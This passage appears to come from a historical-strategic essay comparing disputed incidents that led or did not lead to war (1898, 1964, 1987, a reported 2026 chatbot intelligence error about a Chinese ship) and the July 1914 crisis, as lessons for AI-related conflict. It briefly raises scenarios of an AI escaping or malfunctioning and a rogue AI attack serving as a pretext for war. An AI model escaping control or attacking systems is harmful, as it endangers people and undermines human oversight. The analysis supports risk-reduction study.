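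Nobody played China either. An opposing team might have treated American moves near Taiwan as the start of a war, or offered evidence of attacks on its own systems. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario, perhaps giving players a way to attribute the attack quickly. That could show how much quick attribution helps, but testing whether a wrong attribution leads to war would require an opposing team and a second turn that depended on players' actions in the first.

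## Four disputed incidents and why only two led to war: 1898, 1964, 1987 and 2026

The United States has twice gone to war after Americans blamed another country, probably wrongly, for an attack. In 1898 many Americans blamed Spain for an explosion on a warship, and in 1964 the government blamed North Vietnam for a naval attack that did not happen. In 1987 Iraqi missiles killed 37 American sailors, but the United States accepted an apology and did not go to war. In spring 2026, according to CNN, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo, then called off the operation.

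Only the 2026 incident involved AI. But historians have had decades to work out what happened in the other three and what leaders knew at the time, and nobody can yet work that out for an AI incident.

### The explosion on USS Maine, 1898

Spain had been fighting a revolt in Cuba since 1895. Its army had forced much of the rural population into guarded towns, where probably more than 100,000 people died of hunger and disease. After riots in Havana in January 1898, President William McKinley sent the battleship Maine there to protect Americans. On the evening of 15 February, the front of the ship blew up while it was at anchor, killing more than 260 of the roughly 350 men aboard. The captain, Charles Sigsbee, telegraphed Washington that the public should suspend judgement until it knew more.

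Two days after the explosion, William Randolph Hearst's New York Journal announced that an enemy had destroyed the ship, and it offered a $50,000 reward for evidence to convict the culprit. Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, had already blamed Spanish treachery in a private letter.

A naval board under Captain William Sampson investigated for four weeks. Divers found that part of the keel, the ship's backbone, had bent into an inverted V. The board reasoned that something underneath must have pushed it up. On 21 March it concluded that a mine had exploded under the hull and set off the ship's ammunition, but it could not establish who was responsible. It never called Philip Alger, the Navy's own explosives expert, who had publicly doubted that a mine could set off a ship's ammunition.

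Spanish investigators blamed an explosion inside the ship. They pointed out that witnesses had seen no column of water and that nobody had found dead fish in the harbour, though a mine should have produced both. Spain had proposed a joint investigation, but the United States refused.

Congress voted $50 million for defence on 8 and 9 March, before the board reported. McKinley passed the board's findings to Congress on 28 March and asked for authority to use force on 11 April. Congress declared war two weeks later. Spain had lost by August, and it gave up Cuba, Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines.

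In 1976 Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had led the development of America's nuclear submarines, published *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed*. Two engineers, Ib Hansen and Robert Price, had studied the damage for him using photographs and drawings of the wreck, including some from 1911, when the Army pumped out the water around it. They found no sign of a mine. The most likely cause of the explosion was a fire in a coal bunker next to an ammunition store. The Maine burned soft coal, which can heat up and catch fire by itself, and such fires had already broken out on other American warships.

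This explanation is probable but not certain. A second naval inquiry, in 1911, also blamed a mine, though it put the explosion in a different part of the ship. A computer study for *National Geographic* in 1998 found that either a mine or a coal fire could have caused the damage. But even proof of a mine would not show that Madrid had ordered it. The Spanish government was trying to avoid a war it expected to lose, while Cuban rebels would have welcomed American intervention. The Sampson board treated how the ship sank and who sank it as separate questions, but much of the public did not.

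### The attack that did not happen, 1964

By 1964 the United States was supporting South Vietnam against a communist revolt directed from North Vietnam. On the night of 30–31 July, South Vietnamese commandos in American-supplied boats shelled two North Vietnamese islands. The destroyer USS Maddox was meanwhile collecting radio and radar signals off the coast. On 2 August three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the Maddox, which had fired the first shots as a warning. The torpedoes missed, and the ship's only damage was a single bullet hole.

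President Lyndon Johnson did not retaliate for this real attack. He sent the Maddox back into the Gulf of Tonkin with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy. On the night of 4 August, in bad weather, the two crews reported another attack by torpedo boats and fired at radar contacts for hours. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who flew over the scene looking for the boats, saw none.

Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, re-examined the intercepted North Vietnamese messages in a secret history, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (2001), which the agency declassified in 2005. He concluded that no attack had taken place that night and that North Vietnamese sailors had been recovering the boats the Americans had damaged on 2 August.

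| Evidence of an attack on 4 August | Probable explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Maddox's sonar operators reported more than 20 torpedoes | They were hearing the ship's own propellers, whose noise bounced off its rudders in sharp turns |
| An intercepted message seemed to order an attack | It concerned the salvage of damaged boats |
| Another message seemed to report a battle and the loss of two ships | It probably described the fight on 2 August, and an earlier translation had "comrades" in place of "ships" |

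The real attack made the false one easier to believe, because the sonar operators expected torpedoes and the intelligence analysts expected an order to attack.

Captain John Herrick, who was aboard the Maddox in command of the two destroyers, soon had doubts. Early that afternoon, Washington time, he reported that bad weather and overeager sonarmen might account for many of the contacts, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. He later said he was certain the first ambush had been real. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, whether there might have been no attack. Sharp thought there was a slight chance of that.

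The message about two lost ships convinced them both. They trusted it more than the reports of frightened sailors because it seemed to come from the enemy. But they had seen only an English translation, which the agency had assembled from two intercepts, and the original Vietnamese text has since disappeared. Just before midnight, about ten hours after Herrick's warning, Johnson announced on television that American aircraft were striking North Vietnam.

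Hanyok found no evidence that the White House had asked anybody to invent an attack. He thought the first misreading was an honest mistake. Mid-level staff then chose intelligence that fitted it and left out most of the intercepts, which showed that nothing had happened. Senior officials could have read every report the agency sent them without learning that its own files contradicted the story.

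McNamara told Congress that the evidence was unequivocal and did not mention Herrick's doubts. On 7 August the House of Representatives voted 416–0, and the Senate 88–2, for the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution. It supported the president in taking "all necessary measures to repel any armed attack" on US forces and to prevent further aggression. It also let him send troops to help any country in the region that asked and was covered by an existing defence treaty. The resolution set no end date for these powers. Johnson relied on it to send ground troops, and about 184,000 Americans were in Vietnam by the end of 1965.

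### An apology for 37 deaths, 1987

Iraq and Iran had been at war since 1980, and each attacked ships trading with the other. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf. One exploded, and the other spread burning fuel through the sailors' quarters without exploding.

Iraq said its pilot had mistaken the Stark for an Iranian ship. Saddam Hussein sent President Ronald Reagan a letter of regret the next day, and in 1989 Iraq agreed to pay $27.3 million to the families of the dead. But the two governments never agreed on whether the frigate had been inside the war zone, and Iraq refused to let American investigators question the pilot.

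Washington still had good reasons to accept it. Iraq had nothing to gain from attacking an American warship, because the United States was sharing intelligence with it and wanted Iran to lose the war. Punishing Iraq would have helped Iran. Reagan publicly called Iran "the villain in the piece", although Iran had not fired the missiles. The Navy faulted the Stark's captain for failing to defend his ship, which gave angry Americans someone else to blame.

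A second incident shows how much these political reasons mattered. On 14 April 1988 an Iranian mine badly damaged USS Samuel B. Roberts, a frigate of the same class as the Stark, in the same waters. Ten sailors were hurt and none died, whereas the attack on the Stark had killed 37 people. But the Stark had been attacked by a friendly government, and that attack led to an apology. Iran's government was hostile, and four days after the mine explosion, on the orders of the same president, US forces fought a naval battle with Iran in which they destroyed two oil platforms and sank or crippled several Iranian ships.

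The comparison is imperfect because American forces had caught an Iranian ship laying mines in autumn 1987, so Washington saw the 1988 explosion as part of a campaign, while the attack on the Stark was a single event. Even so, the United States responded much more violently to the incident in which responsibility was less certain. The International Court of Justice later found insufficient evidence that Iran had laid the mine responsible for the 1988 explosion.

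### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

The 2026 incident began that spring, during the American war with Iran, when an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

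Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the fullest summary of how the mistake spread:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this answer into an intelligence report in the standard format.
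4. The report went round the military, which began preparing to intercept the ship.
5. Officials looked more closely at the evidence, found the error and stopped the operation.

By then armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

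All of this comes from four people whom CNN did not name. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* notes that two of them described the boarding party and the other two described the aircraft, so each detail has only two sources. The many later articles mostly repeat CNN and add no independent confirmation. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote a letter asking for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the letter cites public reports and that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures.

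The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story, and it did not answer CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) reports that an unnamed defence official later told the Daily Beast, a news site, that "we do not comment on specific intelligence reports" or alleged operational planning. Silence on secret operations is normal, so it is weak evidence either way.

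If the account is right, the error resembles the one in 1964. Readers of the finished document could not see how weak the evidence was, because the standard format made a chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". In 1964 several people had to make mistakes or leave things out before the false story reached the president, whereas in 2026 one analyst with a chatbot could apparently cause a similar error alone.

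The analyst's trust in the chatbot fits a pattern that *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes. People often overestimate how well a new technology works and so stop looking for its errors, a habit known as automation bias. The article argues that armed forces have strong reasons to test their systems thoroughly before relying on them. But it is mainly about nuclear systems, which go through long official trials, whereas an analyst can open a chatbot at any time. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aimed to give three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading models. According to CNN's sources, there is no single standard for checking those models' output.

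### Would boarding the ship have meant war?

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the incident could have led to human extinction and deserved far more attention than speculation about malicious machines. He is right that this was a more concrete danger than most AI disaster scenarios. But a boarding would still have been several steps from war, and a similar dispute in 1993 ended without any shots being fired.

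In July 1993 American officials said that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US warships and aircraft followed the ship, which waited at sea for about three weeks while the two governments argued. China eventually agreed to let Saudi officials inspect the cargo with American technical advisers present. The inspectors found no such ingredients. The United States refused to apologise, and Chinese officials remained angry for years, but neither government used force.

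Human analysts made the mistake about the Yinhe, so bad intelligence about Chinese cargo is older than AI. The main difference was that in 1993 the United States accused China before acting. This gave China time to offer an inspection, which is much more convincing than a denial. In 2026 American forces were apparently about to act first. If the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby, people could have died before either government knew about the mistake. China is also much stronger than it was in 1993, and its leaders would have found it harder to accept such treatment quietly.

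### What the incidents that led to war had in common

| Incident | Earlier relations | Did American leaders want war? | Time to check | Could the accused explain itself? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maine, 1898 | Hostile over Cuba | Many in Congress did, but the president was reluctant | 41 days until Congress had the board's report | Yes, but Washington refused a joint inquiry |
| Tonkin, 1964 | Openly hostile, with secret raids under way | Officials had plans to escalate, though not before the election | About 10 hours after Herrick's warning | Only in public or through intermediaries |
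| Stark, 1987 | Friendly | No | No deadline | Yes, within a day |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Rivals, but still talking | No sign of it | Unknown, probably hours | Nobody is known to have asked |

Whether these incidents led to war depended less on how much time officials had to check than on who did the checking and whether they went back to the original evidence. The Sampson board had four weeks in 1898 and probably reached the wrong answer, while the officials in 2026 seem to have found the truth with aircraft already in the air. The board's members were naval officers, who would have been uncomfortable concluding that the Navy had stored ammunition next to a fire hazard. In 1964 nobody outside the National Security Agency checked the translation before the bombing.

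A chance to explain was also not enough by itself to prevent war. Spain had diplomats in Washington and offered a joint investigation. North Vietnam had no embassy there, although a Canadian diplomat, Blair Seaborn, had carried messages to Hanoi in June 1964. Hanoi admitted the attack of 2 August and denied the one of 4 August. Its admission should have made the denial more believable, because a government that wanted to hide its attacks would have denied both.

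Hostility and a wish for war fit the outcomes best. In the two incidents that led to war, relations were already bad and influential Americans wanted to fight. Four cases are too few to show which mattered more. The American response to the mine in 1988 suggests that hostility makes leaders quicker to use force even when they do not want a full war.

On 3 July 1988 USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking fighter. Iranian leaders did not believe it was an accident, but eight years of war with Iraq had exhausted them, and they could not expect to win another war against the United States. Two weeks later they accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. A government that expects to lose may choose not to fight, even if it hates the accused country and believes it killed hundreds of people on purpose.

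That is somewhat reassuring about an AI incident between the United States and China. In 1898 and 1964, American leaders faced much weaker countries. A war between nuclear powers would do far more damage to both sides, which in Fearon's account widens the range of settlements they would prefer to fighting.

### Cause or pretext?

The same leaders probably would not have fought Spain without the explosion on the Maine, which makes it a cause of the war rather than a pretext. McKinley, a Civil War veteran, had resisted calls to intervene in Cuba and kept negotiating for weeks after the explosion. The deaths and the board's report made it much harder for him to hold Congress back.

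However, the two countries might have fought anyway. Cuban rebels would accept nothing short of independence, and Spanish ministers feared a revolution at home if they gave up the island without a fight. McKinley's message to Congress dwelt mainly on suffering in Cuba and damage to American interests. It cited the Maine as proof that Spain could not keep order in Havana, an argument that did not depend on Spain having caused the explosion. Without the explosion, there would probably have been no war in April 1898, but there might have been one later that year.

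For others, such as Roosevelt and Hearst, the explosion was a pretext. They had wanted war with Spain before the Maine sailed and would have used almost any incident to promote it.

In 1964 the false report caused the air strikes of 5 August. Johnson had held back after the real attack two days earlier, so he is unlikely to have ordered the strikes without a report of a second. The false report probably did not cause the wider war, because officials had already been planning to bomb the North and had drafted a resolution for Congress in late May, more than two months before the incident. Johnson began bombing again in February 1965, after guerrillas attacked an American base at Pleiku. His adviser McGeorge Bundy later compared such incidents to streetcars, meaning that if the government missed one, another would soon come along.

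The Gulf of Tonkin incident served as a pretext for the Vietnam War, even though Johnson and McNamara seem to have believed the second attack had happened when they ordered the strikes. An honest but mistaken belief can become a pretext once leaders find it useful and stop asking whether it is true. Johnson soon privately doubted the attack, but he kept the powers Congress had given him because of it.

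The distinction matters for AI because accurate evidence about an incident can prevent a war only when the incident itself is the cause. If investigators had quickly shown that the Maine's coal was to blame, McKinley might have kept the peace. If investigators had disproved the attack of 4 August, Johnson would have lost a pretext, but he would probably have found another at Pleiku. An attack by a rogue AI could likewise give a pretext to any leader who wanted to fight the developer's country. Proof that nobody had ordered the attack would make it harder for that leader to start a war, mostly by giving parliaments and allies a reason to refuse.

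### Hotlines

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The hotline has been most useful for explaining a move before the other side misreads it. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israel attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty, killing 34 people, and later apologised for what it called a mistake. Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Soviet forces could watch the aircraft and check whether they did what he had said.

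A similar line to Beijing has often failed because Chinese officials would not take the call. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. American officials blamed outdated maps, but Chinese officials rejected that explanation, and Jiang Zemin, China's president, did not take President Bill Clinton's call for about a week. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders may think that accepting such calls would excuse American actions, or they may need time to agree on a position.

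In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a separate channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which also promised further talks on AI by November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A report that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship had appeared a week earlier. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, reported in the state-run Global Times that Chinese analysts saw it as an argument for cooperation, which was a mild response.

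The new channel should help most when a government or company knows that its AI has escaped or malfunctioned and wants to warn the other side. It would have done little about the ship, because the American officials thought they were dealing with nuclear smuggling and had no reason to report an AI incident until they had found the mistake. They might have asked about the cargo over an ordinary military line, but that would have warned the smugglers if the report had been true. A denial from Beijing would have proved little, though an offer of inspection, as in 1993, would have been useful.

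### An agreement on incidents with autonomous systems

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and some collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. The two navies also met regularly to review recent incidents, which let officers complain to each other professionally without turning every near miss into a public dispute.

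*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model, under which countries would share information about military systems that use machine learning. The agreement could build on existing US–China talks about incidents at sea. If an American drone boat rammed a Chinese ship, officers on both sides would know roughly how such boats behave and whom to ask, which would make it easier to check a claim that the collision was an accident.

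Such an agreement would work less well for software than for ships. Captains can see a vessel come too close, whereas a government may never notice an AI agent in its network, or may be unable to tell whose it is. Each side would also hesitate to explain how its systems fail, because the other could use this knowledge to defeat them. Political quarrels could interrupt the meetings too. China cancelled its maritime safety talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until 2024.

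The proposed agreement might not cover the chatbot in the 2026 incident either, because an analyst was using it for a report, not to steer a vessel or fire a weapon. To catch this kind of error, armed forces need checks inside their intelligence services. They could require analysts to mark every conclusion that came from AI and attach the original evidence, and have a second analyst read that evidence before anyone orders an armed operation. A similar rule in 1964 would have required someone to look at the Vietnamese text.

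Supporters of faster military AI, quoted in CNN's report, argue that the United States must not fall behind a rival that uses it to decide faster. That is a poor reason to skip a check on a cargo ship that needs days to reach port, but a stronger one when a missile warning arrives. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to assess the warning before he decided it was false. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that an officer who trusted an AI system too much would be less likely to make the same decision.

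## July 1914: naval rivalry, railway timetables and fear of a stronger rival

Leaders also had little time to decide in the summer of 1914, when Europe's great powers went to war within five weeks of an assassination. On 28 June Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and decided to punish it. Germany backed Austria-Hungary, while Russia, which was allied with France, backed Serbia.

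The accusation against Serbia was partly right. Stevenson (2016) writes in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* that a secret organisation in Belgrade supplied the bombs and revolvers. Its head, a Serbian officer known as Apis, may have mistaken the archduke for the leader of Vienna's war party and hoped that killing him would postpone a war. But nobody has shown that the Serbian cabinet ordered the murder.

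Historians have blamed technology in three ways for turning this dispute into a general war. Britain and Germany had raced to build battleships, railway timetables had made armies hard to stop once they began to mobilise, and German leaders feared that Russia, with its growing army and railways, would be unbeatable by about 1917.

### The battleship race

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office, wanted two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three that Britain had. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, explains that Tirpitz meant this fleet to have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. He expected Britain to respond by accepting Germany as an equal world power.

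In 1906 the Royal Navy completed HMS Dreadnought, which was faster than earlier battleships and had far more heavy guns. It made older battleships obsolete, and because Britain had the most of them, Germany had a chance to catch up. Germany planned three large ships a year from 1906 and four a year from 1908. Britain approved only two in 1908–09. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, this left Britain with twelve modern capital ships built or under construction, compared with Germany's ten. Parliament then authorised eight for the following year.

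By August 1914 Britain had built or was building 45 such ships, and Germany 26. Germany's total had fallen from 83% of Britain's to 58%, and Germany would have needed 30 ships to meet Tirpitz's ratio.

The German government had largely given up the race by 1912. It stopped adding four ships a year after 1911. That winter, according to Stevenson, it put the army ahead of the navy in its spending plans, partly because a confrontation with France over Morocco had suggested that the fleet was a poor means of political pressure. Tirpitz, who had not given up, helped block an agreement with Britain to limit both fleets. In June 1912 parliament passed another navy law with a target of 61 capital ships, but most of the new money went to the army.

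It is therefore hard to blame the war on the naval race. Bönker concludes that the race did not cause the decision to fight, and Britain, Germany's rival at sea, was the last of the five great powers to enter the war. The race probably did make Britain more willing to join, because years of rivalry had led British ministers and voters to see Germany as a threat.

### Eight days of mobilisation

Most soldiers in a large European army were reservists with civilian jobs. Mobilisation meant calling them up, equipping them and taking them towards the border by train. Ham's *War by train timetable* cites Stevenson's figure of about 10,000 trains for France alone. Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes a historian who put the capacity of a double-track line at 60 trains a day, five times as many as in 1870. Even ten such lines would have needed nearly 17 days to carry 10,000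 trains. Staff officers spent years on the timetables and could not write new ones during a crisis.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its Schlieffen Plan was to send most of the army through Belgium, defeat France in six weeks while Russia was still gathering its troops, and then turn east. Sass's *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* describes Russian mobilisation as starting a clock, because every day Russia gained left Germany less time to beat France. German troops also had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège within days, so German mobilisation led almost at once to an invasion.

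The two most important Germans in the crisis were the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke. Russian ministers decided on 24 and 25 July to begin secret preparations for mobilisation, and German intelligence soon noticed.

| Date | What governments did | What the timetables constrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | Nothing, since its army could not invade for another two weeks |
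| 29 July | Russia mobilises against Austria-Hungary only; Britain warns Germany that it would probably join a general war | Russia's choice of a limited response |
| 30 July | Bethmann urges Austria-Hungary to negotiate; the Tsar agrees to general mobilisation | Russia's choice again |
| 31 July | Germany learns of Russia's general mobilisation and gives it 12 hours to stop; Austria-Hungary mobilises fully | How long Germany could wait |
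| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia; France and Germany mobilise | Germany's ability to fight Russia alone |
| 2 August | Germany enters Luxembourg and demands passage through Belgium | The route to France |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France; Belgium refuses passage | Germany's ability to leave France alone |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany | The date of the invasion, but not Britain's decision |

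Russia's generals had no workable timetable for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone, and they warned that trying to do so would disrupt any general mobilisation that followed. The Tsar therefore could not easily threaten Austria-Hungary without also threatening Germany. He approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening and approved it again the next afternoon.

The tightest constraint came on 1 August, when the Kaiser misunderstood a message from London, thought he could fight only Russia, and told Moltke to send the whole army east. HistoryNet quotes Moltke's reply: "The deployment of millions cannot be improvised." The general staff had stopped preparing a separate plan for an eastern war in 1913. After the war, according to Weapons and Warfare, the head of the army's railway division, General von Staab, wrote a book to prove that he could have moved four of the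 seven armies east by 15 August. Staab was defending his department's reputation, but if he was even roughly right, Moltke objected partly because he preferred the existing plan, not only because of the timetable.

Politicians sometimes overruled generals who wanted to move quickly. On 30 July the French government pulled its border forces back ten kilometres (Rickard 2007, *30 July 1914*). According to an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, leaders gave up the military advantage of a sudden strike because they wanted their own people to believe the war was defensive.

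German leaders may also have overestimated what speed could achieve. Van Evera (1984) argues that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a growing advantage, but Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly. If German leaders had trusted their defences, they could have waited while Russia mobilised.

### Russia in 1917 and the arithmetic of preventive war

Defeat by Japan in 1905 had left Russia too weak to threaten Germany, but good harvests after 1909 helped pay for its recovery. In December 1913 Russia and France agreed on new railways that by 1917–18 would carry Russia's mobilised divisions to the front up to 30% faster. On 7 July 1914, nine days after the murder in Sarajevo, the Russian parliament gave final approval to the Great Programme, a four-year expansion of the army. If Russia's whole mobilisation had sped up by 30%, the six weeks in the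 German plan would have shrunk to between four and five.

Stevenson shows that 1914 was also a good moment for Germany. Its army had completed most of an expansion approved in 1913, while two-thirds of the men in the French army were new conscripts. Germany would struggle to pay for another expansion, because its budget was in deficit and it had needed Socialist votes for a special wealth tax. The difficulty was more political than economic, since Germany was spending only about 3.5% of its national income on defence.

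About two months before the war, Moltke said, "We are ready, and the sooner the better," as quoted in DW's *Helmuth von Moltke* (2014). In 1918 Bethmann admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He said the army had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, "but not in two years".

A simple example shows when this reasoning leads to war. Suppose a prize worth 1 is at stake today and again in a few years, and a war today would settle both disputes. A declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning now, and war would do it damage worth 0.1. Fighting now is therefore worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to that state.

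If the state waits, the most it can get today is 1.0, if its rival concedes everything. By the second dispute, its chance of winning will have fallen to 0.1. Fighting then would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so a rival that offers only as much as it must will offer nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.0 in total, and the state does better by attacking. The rival might promise to be generous later, but in Fearon's account of war, nobody can make it keep the promise.

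If the state's chance of winning later is 0.5 instead, it can count on 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in the second dispute. Waiting can yield 1.4, so peace is possible. With these figures, no concession today can prevent a war unless the state's chance of winning later is at least 0.4.

| Chance of winning now | Chance later | Cost of war | Value of war now | Most that waiting can yield | Peace possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
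| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Yes |

Moltke was not confident of winning in 1914, which makes the last row a problem for anyone using this logic to explain the war. In 1905 he had expected even a war against France alone to be a "long and tedious struggle", and in 1914 he thought Germany was only "more or less a match" for its enemies. The state in the example should prefer a generous settlement when it has an even chance of winning now. But nobody was offering Germany one, and its leaders expected to face a stronger Russia for decades, not just in one more dispute. According to 1914-1918-Online's *July Crisis 1914*, every great-power government also believed that a major war was coming soon. Leaders who think they will have to fight anyway are much better off fighting while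 their chances are even than waiting until those chances are poor.

### Accident, plan or gamble?

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". On this view, no government wanted a general war, but the mobilisation plans left them no choice. Derrick suggests that the alliances may have mattered more and that railways only speeded up the crisis.

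The German historian Fritz Fischer made almost the opposite argument in the 1960s. He held that German leaders had decided by early July to use the murder to start a war with France and Russia, and that they then waited for Russia to mobilise so that they would have a pretext and could blame Russia.

Marc Trachtenberg disputes both accounts in *New Light on 1914?*, a collection by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017). He argues against Taylor that leaders understood what mobilisation meant. About a week before the end of July, Bethmann said that if Russia mobilised, Germany would "have to strike immediately". Russian ministers tried to hide their early preparations, which they would not have needed to do if they had thought them harmless.

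Trachtenberg adds that the danger of war helped to start negotiations as well as end them. Bethmann had supported Austria-Hungary for weeks because he thought Russia was bluffing. When he learned that Russia was mobilising against Austria-Hungary, he changed his mind, and at three in the morning on 30 July he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Russia's general mobilisation that afternoon made it too dangerous for him to wait, which left almost no time to negotiate.

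Trachtenberg answers Fischer largely by disputing his evidence. Fischer quoted Bethmann as telling Prussian ministers on 30 July that Russian mobilisation need not lead to war. Trachtenberg shows that Bethmann was repeating the Russian foreign minister's argument and talking about the limited mobilisation, since Germany did not yet know about the general one. Fischer had also claimed that the Kaiser and his commanders decided on war in December 1912, but in 1988 he denied ever having said so.

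Trachtenberg also finds preventive thinking in France. General Édouard de Castelnau, the army's second-highest officer, wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic opportunity. On 6 August President Raymond Poincaré worried that the Germans might accept an American offer to mediate, because peace would leave Germany as strong as before.

Two other contributors to the collection still put most of the blame on Germany. Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a limited one against Serbia, while France and Russia mobilised because they thought Germany was about to attack. Stephen Schuker replies that in France and Russia it was mostly generals who thought about preventive war, and they had less power than Germany's generals. He points out that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would become hostile once it had rearmed. Robert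 Jervis, who introduces the essays, still thinks Germany's fear of Russia was reasonable.

Trachtenberg is convincing about the timetables. They left little time for diplomacy at the end of July, but governments had chosen the plans and knew the risks. His French parallels are weaker, because Poincaré made his remark three days after Germany had declared war on France, so it is little evidence of whether he would have started a war himself. Most of these historians accept that fear of Russia influenced German policy, but they disagree about how far it excuses Germany. Some specialists, including Hew Strachan, reject the claim that this fear influenced German policy.

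### What carries over to AI

Of the three parallels with 1914, fear of a stronger rival applies best to AI. A government that expected a foreign AI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage would be like the state whose chance falls from 0.7 to 0.1. The fall could also take much less time than the four years planned for Russia's rearmament. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war would be most likely if one side could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. They add that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a war between the United States and China to begin.

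Two differences from 1914 make peace easier to keep. A war between nuclear powers would do far more damage to both sides, as in the row of the table where the loss from war is 0.5. The weaker side might also be able to steal the leader's model, whereas Germany could not have stolen Russia's railways or population. If theft raised the weaker side's later chance from 0.1 to 0.5, it would no longer have to attack. But in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the same theft would make an AI disaster more likely.

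Automated weapons could have an effect similar to that of mobilisation timetables. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and suggest that states losing ground might be tempted to copy it. In 1914 Bethmann had time to send a telegram in the middle of the night, but two automated systems responding to each other might leave no time for such a message. This danger would come from military plans, however, which a government could refuse to adopt.

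Of the three parallels with 1914, the naval race is the weakest guide to how AI could start a war. Britain and Germany could count each other's dreadnoughts, and by 1912 Germany could see that it was losing. AI laboratories hide their best work, so a government might keep racing long after it had fallen behind, or panic when it was ahead. An AI race could make the public in each country more hostile to the other, as the naval race did, but that would not by itself give either side a reason to attack.

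Public boasting about an AI race is poor evidence that leaders are considering a preventive war. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but he also says the United States is ahead, and a government that expects to stay ahead has no reason to fight before its position gets worse. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. A secret assessment giving a date after which the rival would be unbeatable, like the two years that German generals gave Bethmann, would be better evidence, especially if the government then prepared to strike before that date. It would be stronger evidence still if the government refused a good offer on a current dispute because no offer could make up for the rival's future strength. To show that something like the 1914 timetables played a part, investigators would need to find a leader who wanted to wait or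 respond in a limited way, and commanders who had no plan for doing so.

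## Striking a rival's programme first: Iraq, Iran and proposals for AI

A government that fears a rival's future strength can try to destroy only the programme that worries it, instead of fighting the whole country as Germany did in 1914. Israel and the United States have tried this against Iraq and Iran, and some American strategists now expect states to threaten one another's AI projects in the same way.

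### Osirak, 1981

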